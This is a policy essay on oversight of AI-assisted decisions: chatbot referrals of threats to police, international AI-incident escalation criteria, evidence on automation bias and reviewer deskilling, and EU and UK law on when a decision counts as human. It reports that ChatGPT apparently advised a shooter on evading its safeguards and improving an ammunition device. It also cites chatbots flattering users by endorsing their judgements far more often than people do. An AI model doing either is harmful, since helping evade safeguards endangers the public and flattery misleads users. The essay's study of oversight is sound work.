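Under the threshold formula, OpenAI should refer a case with a 1-in-5,000 chance of a killing if missing a killer is more than about 5,000 times as bad as making a needless report. Many people would accept that ratio. But the formula treats each report separately, so it doesn't account for the total number a police force has to handle.

Each needless report also exposes a private conversation, often about illness or despair, to the police. An unexpected police visit can frighten, and sometimes endanger, a person in a mental health crisis. People who fear such a visit may stop confiding in a chatbot or move to a service that nobody monitors. Many conversations about violence are harmless because users are writing fiction, discussing the news or asking about history.

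*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of severe mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. Few of them are likely to be a danger to others. If OpenAI referred 1% of the 500,000 to the police each week, forces would receive 260,000 reports a year.

Older reporting systems give some idea of what happens next. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The centre received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and marked about 64,000 of them, or one in 570, as urgent. The total dropped to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could now bundle related reports, so the count is a poor measure of the amount of abuse. Stanford's Internet Observatory, which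 interviewed police, platforms and NCMEC staff for a 2024 report, heard estimates that roughly 5% to 8% of reports in the United States led to an arrest. Officers struggled to tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger. Companies face penalties for failing to report but not for reporting too much, so many reports contain little that an investigator can use.

Banks have a similar duty to report suspicious activity. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports prompted a follow-up from law enforcement.

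That 4% understates the value of the reports, because investigators also search them later, when they already have a suspect's name. A weak report about Van Rootselaar might have been useful in the same way if officers called to the fire could have looked her up. But that would require the police to keep files on very large numbers of people for things they once typed to a chatbot.

The danger of overload depends on whether the police can rank what they receive. Suppose they can properly investigate 2,000 reports a year and choose at random when there are more. (All the figures are invented.)

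| Referral rule | Reports a year | Reports about someone planning an attack | Planners the police find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Looser | 10,000 | 60 | 12 |
| Very loose | 100,000 | 80 | About 2 |

The very loose rule refers twice as many planners as the strict rule, yet the police find about a twentieth as many as they do under the strict one. But if the company marks the 1,000 strongest reports as urgent, the police can investigate those first and still find the original 40 planners, plus a few more in the remaining time. So the overload argument applies mainly to unranked reports, while the privacy objection applies however well a company ranks them.

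Ranking referrals requires good evidence from the sender. A reviewer who has read the whole conversation can explain what the user wrote, what seems to be fiction, and why the threat looks real. In child-abuse cases, US police may need a warrant to open a file if the company has not indicated that an employee viewed it. OpenAI's human review could make its referrals much more useful than an automatic feed of flags if the reviewers' reasoning reaches the police along with the chat.

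### Criteria for international AI incidents

Governments face the same problem when they decide which AI incidents deserve attention from other countries. Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure with eight criteria and applied it to ten incidents, most of them real and well documented. The first step is to check whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within scope. Some events, such as AI help with a biological weapon or a developer losing control of a system, then trigger escalation immediately, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, whether it is irreversible, and near misses.

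Of the ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to a milder alert and three to no international response. The procedure worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, and less well for harms that build up slowly.

Gomez and colleagues trace the difficulties to three layers: data (what anyone can detect), definitions (what counts as an incident and how to score the harm), and triggers (the thresholds and rules for acting). A gap in an earlier layer affects later ones, since a trigger cannot work if nobody holds the data it needs. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's looser criteria fixed a trigger, but they could not have helped with the second account while the company did not know whose it was.

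The study also identifies four patterns in current rules that cause incidents to go undetected. Most of its examples come from the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models.

| Pattern | Example | What can go undetected | Practice in another field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for confirmed harm | Under SB 53, the theft of a model counts only after death, injury or property damage | A developer sees its model help with a weapon but never learns what happened next | Countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization |
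| Judging each incident alone | SB 53 has no rule for adding incidents together | The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, each perhaps only moderately serious by itself | EU financial firms must group computer failures that share a cause |
| Legal thresholds that nobody can test | The AI Act refers to infringements of duties that protect fundamental rights | Developers have no measurable sign that an infringement has occurred | EU financial rules use figures such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption |
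| Treating an ongoing condition as a single event | The AI Act's reporting duty assumes a distinct incident | Psychological harm continues at a low level among many users | Banks escalate when fraud losses rise above a set tolerance |

A precise number can be a bad threshold too. Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight victims and injured about 25, so it would not meet that threshold even if AI had been the sole cause.

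One proposal for ongoing harms is regular monitoring with an agreed tolerance. Developers would first have to adopt common categories, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things. They would then need to track those categories continuously and agree on how large a rise should trigger a report. This avoids a permanent alarm, but if 500,000 people a week are in trouble when monitoring starts, that number becomes the baseline, and a company could meet its tolerance for years without helping any of them. Regulators would need to limit the number of people affected as well as the increase.

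Tumbler Ridge was one of the ten incidents, and the procedure produced no international response. Gomez and colleagues classed ChatGPT as a possible way of detecting the danger, not as part of its cause. The magazine Mother Jones later reported, according to The Canadian Press, that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on evading its safeguards and on improving an ammunition device. If the logs confirm this, the answer to the first criterion could change. The procedure also takes a narrow view of what crosses a border. The shooting was confined to one Canadian town, but the warning signs were in California, and only an American company could have passed them on.

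The study is limited because its researchers tested their own procedure on only ten incidents and made judgement calls that others might dispute. They are more convincing when they argue that AI developers see most early signs of danger but have the least institutional incentive to report them, which supports making some reports mandatory. NCMEC's experience suggests that a law requiring reports should also specify what evidence they must contain and require the recipient to tell the sender which ones were useful.

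## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Escalation is useful only if the person who receives a case can tell when the software is wrong. Reviewers miss some of its errors and add new ones by overriding correct outputs. Suppose the software gets 5% of cases wrong and reviewers fix 40% of those errors, which leaves 3% of cases wrong. If they also override 3% of the correct outputs, they add errors in another 2.85% of cases, and the total error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%.

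### The break-even point

Call the machine's error rate e, the share of its errors that reviewers fix f, and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override w. After review, the error rate is e × (1 − f) + (1 − e) × w. Review lowers it only when

e × f > (1 − e) × w.

When the machine is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers fix errors at more than 19 times the rate at which they spoil correct outputs. If they spoil 3% of correct outputs, they have to fix more than 57% of errors. The table shows how the reviewers from the first example would affect the results of machines of different quality.

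| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 5.85% |
| 7% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 14.4% |
| 50% | 31.5% |

The same reviewers cut a poor detector's errors by more than a quarter but more than triple the errors of a very good one. A bank that buys a better detector should therefore measure its reviewers' performance again, because reviewers who used to reduce errors may now add them.

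If a case has only two possible outcomes, review reduces the number of errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. In the first example, 1,000 cases produce 20 good overrides and about 28 bad ones, so only 41% are right.

The result also depends on which cases people review. The bank's analysts see only flagged payments, and about 91% of those flags are false. If the analysts release 40% of the 9,990 honest payments and 3% of the 950 frauds, they correct 3,996 false alarms and let about 29 frauds through. This does more good than harm even if a missed fraud is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Mediocre reviewers are well worth having for flags like these, but they could do harm if the bank also asked them to second-guess the payments that its detector clears.

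### What reviewers do with a wrong answer

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert, as researchers had long suspected officials would. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and was attributed to either an algorithm or an expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. But in the second experiment, 904 people followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. A reviewer who behaves this way may fix a respectable share of errors overall while leaving most of those that harm one group.

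The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

The direction of the error may matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to regrade an exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, which made the 5 harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, which made it lenient. About half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI had. All of them saw a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting.

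When the initial mark was harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the initial one, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had. The difference is 14%, or 22% after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for teachers' characteristics. When the initial mark was lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

The label had a smaller effect than the mark itself. Even when teachers had a checklist and the mark was attributed to a colleague, they left a gap nearly half as large as the original error when the mark was too harsh, and about two-thirds as large when it was too lenient. Some of this may be carelessness, since each teacher graded one invented exercise in return for a €0.50 donation to charity.

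Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the AI's strictness as a sign of competence, but the evidence for this is weak. Teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both scenarios.

A reviewer can also face a machine that used to work well but no longer does. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The instructions gave its accuracy as 96%, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

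Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time on the first ten recordings and 58% on the last ten. On the first ten, they would have done better by copying the AI, and their score implies that they rejected at least 9% of its correct answers. On the last ten, they did better than the AI but worse than participants did without it. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

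Half of the participants recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these first answers held steady, but participants' confidence in them fell, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI. They may have taken each disagreement as a sign that their own judgment was slipping. Real malfunctions are rarely so sudden or complete, which should make them harder to notice. Doctors on a ward also have less time than the volunteers did, but they have other information about the patient, which the volunteers lacked.

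A trial in Colorado had more encouraging results. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with the state's unemployment insurance office, where staff often have to ask a worker or employer more questions before deciding a claim. Eight adjudicators drafted such questions for old claims, with an AI's suggestions in some weeks and without them in others. They produced 788 drafts, and six quality reviewers and managers compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

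The AI saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and the quality reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with its help. All eight adjudicators still called it useful. They sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and discarded it about 1% of the time. The quality reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the AI's original drafts.

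Magesh and colleagues found little evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. But they planted no errors, so the trial measured whether experienced staff improve a passable draft, which is easier than noticing a wrong one. The form of the task may also help, because reviewers are more likely to edit a list of questions than a score of 91 on a frozen payment, which they can accept with a click.

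### Why reviewers let errors through

Expertise does not protect people from automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

Reviewers miss errors partly because checking takes effort. Participants in the fact-checking experiment described earlier spent less time on a statement when the AI's confidence was high. This saves work if the AI is usually right, but it means people check its confident errors least. Long runs of correct outputs also make people less vigilant, as Fitts and his colleagues warned. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation installs an automatic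 system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working, which she called "an impossible task".

Reviewers also have to consider the blame they could face. Suppose an analyst gets five times as much blame for wrongly overriding the software as for wrongly going along with it. By Elkan's formula, she is safest overriding only when she is more than 83% sure that the software is wrong. If she is 75% sure, she will probably confirm the freeze, and training on automation bias will not change her mind because she has judged her own interests correctly.

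From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS also says that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

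Reviewers sometimes do not regard a biased output as an error. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer that relies on such staff to remove bias needs to make fairness part of their job.

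### Loss of skill

Reviewers who use a machine for months may get worse at the task it helps with. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

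That would be a serious loss, but the study could not rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or the season, and the confidence interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The Hospitalist reports that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which the Polish researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. Chance could produce the same pattern, since a centre that does unusually well for three months will tend to do less well in the next three.

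Other research gives some reason for optimism. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result "a reassuring signal". Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, though they followed only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a report on a Norwegian trial, still describes the evidence as scarce. Even so, Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

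Even a moderate loss of skill among reviewers could turn useful review into harmful review. If a machine errs in 5% of cases, reviewers who fix 60% of its errors and spoil 3% of its correct outputs lower the overall error rate to 4.85%. If their skill declines until they fix only 40% of its errors, the overall rate rises to 5.85%. A bank could guard against this by having analysts decide some payments each week without seeing the machine's score, which would give them practice and show the bank whether their skill was declining.

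### Judging before seeing the answer

One popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's, but this did not help in the heart-sound trial. On the last ten recordings, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 65% for those who saw it from the start. With 24 people in each group, the difference may be due to chance.

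Participants lost accuracy when they revised their answers. A hospital could instead keep the doctor's first answer, send any disagreement with the AI to a second doctor, and count the disagreements. If doctors are right 80% of the time on their own and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they would disagree with the AI in at least 80% of the cases it gets wrong.

| AI's accuracy | Doctors' first answers that disagree with the AI |
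| --- | --- |
| 90% | 26% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 80% |

The 24 participants who answered first made 240 such judgements at each stage. Few participants noticed the decline, but a jump from 26% to 44% would be obvious to anyone who added up the judgements. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect malfunctions, because they can track results across many patients. Judging first may therefore be more useful for monitoring the machine than for improving each decision.

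### Planted errors and training

Airports keep X-ray screeners alert by inserting fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals and telling the screeners at once whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions, mainly to maintain their attention.

The bank can also use planted cases to measure reviewers' accuracy. If it plants 100 wrongly frozen payments and analysts release 40, it can estimate that they fix 40% of such errors, give or take ten percentage points. Measuring how often they overturn correct outputs takes more work because the rate is lower. To estimate a rate of 3% to within one point, the bank would need about 1,000 cases, or 167 hours of analysts' time at ten minutes each. The planted errors must also resemble the detector's real ones, or the bank will learn only that its analysts can spot obvious fakes.

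The same cases could serve as training material. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. Other researchers doubt that training can do much to close the gap between people and a more accurate machine, as Laux (2023) notes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*.

General familiarity with technology probably isn't enough for reviewers to catch the machine's errors. In the grading experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and no clear effect on the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, however. Experience on the job may not be enough either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

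Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, is helping to develop a training programme for teachers. "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," she said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. She wants to show teachers how and when their judgement is likely to fail. Schlicker and colleagues think that quoting the AI's 96% accuracy in the heart-sound trial may have led participants to overestimate the system, so trainers should also explain where a system fails and how staff would recognise a decline in its performance.

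### Explanations

Explanations can increase automation bias as well as reduce it. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their accuracy dropped when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Bansal and colleagues (2021) also found that explanations can make people rely on a system too much. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right.

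These results are compatible if the value of an explanation depends on whether it makes the answer easier to check. An explanation such as "unusual payee, unusual amount" sounds reasonable whether or not the payment is fraudulent, but an analyst can verify a list of the twelve strangers who paid the same account that week. In the Google DeepMind study described earlier, raters likewise did better with the AI's evidence alone than when they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence.

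The EDPS is also concerned that an explanation usually describes how a system handles ordinary cases and may not show whether it can handle an unusual one. Reviewers are most useful in unusual cases, so they also need to know when a case is unlike those the system learned from.

### Time, staffing and records

The Colorado trial is weak evidence that better working conditions help. Quality reviewers compared questions that adjudicators wrote during the trial, without AI, with those that staff had originally sent for the same claims. They preferred the new questions 56% of the time and the old ones 26%. During the trial, the adjudicators had no backlog and could see the relevant material on one screen. They also knew that researchers were studying them, and managers may have picked better staff than average, so the trial does not show how much the extra time contributed.

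Careful review takes a lot of staff time. Suppose that a machine errs in 5% of cases, and that ten more minutes per case raised the share of errors fixed from 40% to 60%. Reviewers would spend about 17 more hours on every 100 cases to fix one more error. That might be worthwhile for cancer scans but not for £20 payments. Reviewers also need more than time. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for useful review by clinicians: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene.

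Many institutions could learn more from their records of overrides. An outside audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate is worrying only if the software was wrong in more than 5% of cases, or if officers overrode it when it was right. For example, suppose two analysts each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50. Both follow the software 95% of the time, even if one catches every error and the other overrides only correct outputs.

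| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Errors fixed | 40 | 5 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 10 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 90 |

Analysts A and B both agree with the software 95% of the time, but A removes more than half of its errors and B nearly doubles them. To show this difference, a log has to record how cases turned out, including a sample of those in which the analyst agreed with the software.

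Logging can also discourage overrides. If analysts must write a reason when they override the software but not when they accept its output, accepting is less work and leaves less evidence that could be used against them. The bank could avoid this by requiring reasons for a random sample of both overrides and acceptances.

### Planning for fallible reviewers

The EDPS doubts that adding a person to a process will improve it unless the organisation around that person also changes. In its report, the EDPS lists twelve assumptions that it considers wrong or too optimistic, and the bank could make every one of them.

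| Assumption | How it could fail at the bank |
| --- | --- |
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | Criminals invent a scam that is absent from its training data |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It gives the new scam a low score, so no analyst sees it |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The analyst reads the score before the file |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Analysts confirm freezes without opening the file |
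| Reviewers have the authority to decide | A manager questions every release |
| People and machines do better together | Analysts spoil more correct outputs than they fix errors |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Releasing a payment requires a form that takes twenty minutes |
| Explanations improve oversight | A tidy list of reasons makes a wrong score convincing |
| Oversight can make up for the system's faults | Managers keep a poor detector because staff check its output |
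| Reviewers know what to do | Nobody has told them what would justify a release |
| Reviewers are able to do it | After 200 routine files, the analyst has stopped concentrating |
| Reviewers intend to protect the people affected | Bonuses depend only on the number of frauds stopped |

The list works well as a checklist for designing a review process. It is less useful for deciding what to fix first, because the EDPS supports many of the items with examples of failure, which don't show how common each problem is.

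Laux proposes rules for institutions that expect their overseers to fail. He starts from an idea in democratic theory, that people can reasonably trust a government when elections, courts and divided powers guard against bad officials. Applied to AI oversight, mainly in the public sector, this gives six principles:

- an institution must justify its use of the system and show evidence that the oversight works;
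- auditors and similar overseers serve limited terms, so that they don't become dependent on those they check;
- several people share important decisions;
- no oversight body has unlimited powers;
- people can appeal and hold failed overseers to account;
- the institution publishes how its oversight works and how well it performs.

Some of these measures apply only to certain overseers. Laux distinguishes people whose judgement helps to produce a decision from people who correct it afterwards. Baum and Laux (2026) develop this distinction further in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* because they find phrases such as "human in the loop" too ambiguous. Limited terms of office are meant for outside auditors and other correctors, but even for them they have a drawback, because an auditor who has just learned how a system works may have to leave.

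The draft of the EU's AI Act that Laux analysed required two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place. Laux thinks a second person could guard against bad motives but would add little accuracy, and recommends a third if accuracy is the aim. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority verdict will be right 78% of the time. If all three have seen the same wrong score from the machine, their mistakes will be related and the gain will be smaller.

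Laux expects all the applicable principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure they will improve competence. That seems right, because appeals and published results might have helped in the Polish job centres, where managers discouraged overrides. They would have helped less with the heart-sound participants, who often failed to correct the AI even though they had no evident reason to defer to it. The demand for evidence is the most useful principle for both problems, because it would require institutions to find out how many errors their reviewers fix and how many they add.

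### Colleagues, developers and the people affected

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that research and regulation focus too much on one person and one machine. She draws on work by the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing develops through interactions with other people. If so, reviewers' ability to catch errors depends on their relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people whose cases they decide.

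AI may lead professionals to ask one another for advice less often, because a precise risk score can make a colleague's opinion seem unnecessary. They would then get less practice at handling disagreement. Banks cites a study in which leading chatbots endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the chatbots that agreed with them. She concludes that professionals need to maintain their relations with one another, particularly those that involve conflict.

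Developers also depend on reviewers. An analyst may know that customers often send large sums to a new account just before they move house, while a data scientist knows whether the detector can allow for this. Neither can fix the false alarms from these transfers alone. Banks wants developers to study how professionals work together in practice, and professionals to help choose data and monitor models.

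Her argument is plausible, but the chatbot study did not test people who review a detector's output. The heart-sound trial gives it some indirect support. Each participant worked alone, and many seem to have doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Colleagues who compared notes might have realised sooner that the AI was at fault. Or they might have reassured one another that it was fine, since groups sometimes amplify their members' errors, as Laux points out. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial and having half of the doctors meet after every ten recordings to discuss the cases where they had disagreed with the AI.

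## When the law treats a decision as human

European data protection law gives people extra rights against decisions that software makes alone. An institution can therefore avoid some legal duties by adding a human reviewer, even if the reviewer catches few errors. Courts and regulators have not settled on how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

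Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right against decisions "based solely on automated processing" when these change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. The right covers profiling, which is the use of personal data to assess or predict things like a person's finances or behaviour. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

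In guidance finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected the apparent meaning of "solely", under which one click by an employee would be enough.

Many cases remain doubtful. Suppose the bank's analyst opens a file for twenty seconds, sees a score of 91 and refuses the payment. The analyst had the power to release it, and the bank can truthfully tell the customer that a person decided. Whether this was more than a token gesture depends on what the analyst read and thought about, which the customer can't see.

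### The SCHUFA judgment

The question gets harder when one company produces the score and another acts on it. Schufa, Germany's main credit agency, sells scores to banks and other businesses but does not make loans. After a lender turned down one woman, Schufa told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms. It refused to say more, citing business confidentiality.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The Court also wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. Schufa, the credit agency, would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not because it had not calculated it.

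So a bank employee at the end of the process does not necessarily make the decision human. In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that it makes a score's legal status depend on what the buyer does with it, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another. Schufa must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision. US law avoids the problem by requiring credit agencies to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores.

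Another difficulty with "in almost all cases" is that it measures the score's influence rather than the care staff take. A lender with a good scoring system and diligent staff would also follow the score in nearly every case. To tell such a lender from a careless one, a court would need records of what staff looked at before they agreed with the score.

### What counts as proof

The Court left national courts to decide in each case whether a score had played the determining role, and German courts disagreed about how to do this. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes the split as it stood about two years after the judgment.

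| Court | Position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leipzig Regional Court, May 2024 | An abstract risk that the score determines decisions is enough | Banned the automated scoring |
| Bamberg Regional Court, March 2025 | Inferred a determining role from the score's commercial use and letters from banks | Banned the automated scoring and awarded €1,000 |
| Bayreuth Regional Court, April 2025 | Presumed a determining role unless Schufa disproved it | Awarded €3,000 for several violations |
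| Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg, 2025 | Required specific proof that the score determined the decision in question | Rejected the claims |

Schufa announced appeals against the first three rulings. The higher courts relied partly on German rules that require lenders to consider income and assets as well as the score, which makes it less safe to presume that the score determined the lender's decision. *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (OLG München, July 2025) likewise allows no injunction unless the claimant shows that a decision rested mainly on the score.

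This is a lot to ask of an applicant who has received a two-line refusal, because the bank holds the evidence of how it weighed the score, and neither the applicant nor Schufa can see it.

In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier to prove that a credit score played a role in a refusal. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, the court accepted the timing as sufficient evidence when a refusal closely followed the transmission of a score. It also required explanations that people can understand. Pfitzer describes a man who had received only a table of his scores from Schufa, with no explanation of why the predicted probability that he would pay, as reported to a single bank, had varied between 2.13% and 22.43% within a year. The court sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports.

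Timing is good evidence that a bank used the score, but weaker evidence that it considered little else. If the bank did consider more, it can produce its file to show this. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (roughly, "transparency only once it hurts"), doubts that the rulings help consumers and warns that they set a dangerous course, even though Schufa is already replacing the scoring model they concerned.

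The Austrian data protection authority had an easier case. A consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. According to datenschutz notizen, the authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. In September 2025, it ruled against both the supplier and KSV1870, the credit agency whose score the supplier had used (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). KSV1870 may no longer calculate and pass on scores about this consumer for automated decisions unless the consumer agrees.

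The supplier could rely on the contract exception, but KSV1870 could not, because it had no contract with the consumer. The authority reprimanded the supplier only for its lack of transparency. The order protects one complainant, so its wider importance depends on whether others complain and whether the authority treats them the same way. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) restated that a score is a decision if it decisively guides what someone else does.

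### From a ban to safeguards in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender can now let software refuse a loan without showing that one of the old exceptions applies, as long as it provides the required safeguards. The change does not apply to earlier decisions.

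Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Software may make these decisions on its own only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law requires it and there is a substantial public interest. Before the law passed, Summers (2025) objected in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* that it would "quietly water down" the existing limits on full automation.

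Article 22A defines a "solely" automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether a decision meets this definition must consider how far it relies on profiling. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define "meaningful" any further, although Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not qualify.

The Act sets a much lower bar for treating the intelligence services' decisions as human. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never opened the file.

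### The regulator's tests

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things a person should do or have for their involvement to be meaningful, and the bank could fall short on any of them.

| The reviewer should | How the bank could fail |
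| --- | --- |
| Review the decision at a point where this can change the outcome | The analyst sees the file after the bank has returned the payment |
| Be able to influence the outcome | The screen offers only "confirm" |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Every release needs a manager's signature |
| Understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Nobody has told analysts what a score of 91 means |
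| Consider the relevant data and factors | The analyst reads the score but not the payment history |

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional checks, such as random audits, are useful for finding errors but do not change the legal status of automated cases, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement.

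Timing matters most for the bank, because the ICO wants the human involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. It gives freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. The bank's software freezes the £4,000 payment and an analyst phones forty minutes later, so the freeze is not a human decision, even if a later refusal is. The bank might argue that delaying one payment is too minor to count, which would be true for many customers but not for someone about to lose a flat. The draft says an organisation that cannot reliably tell who will suffer serious effects should give the safeguards to everyone.

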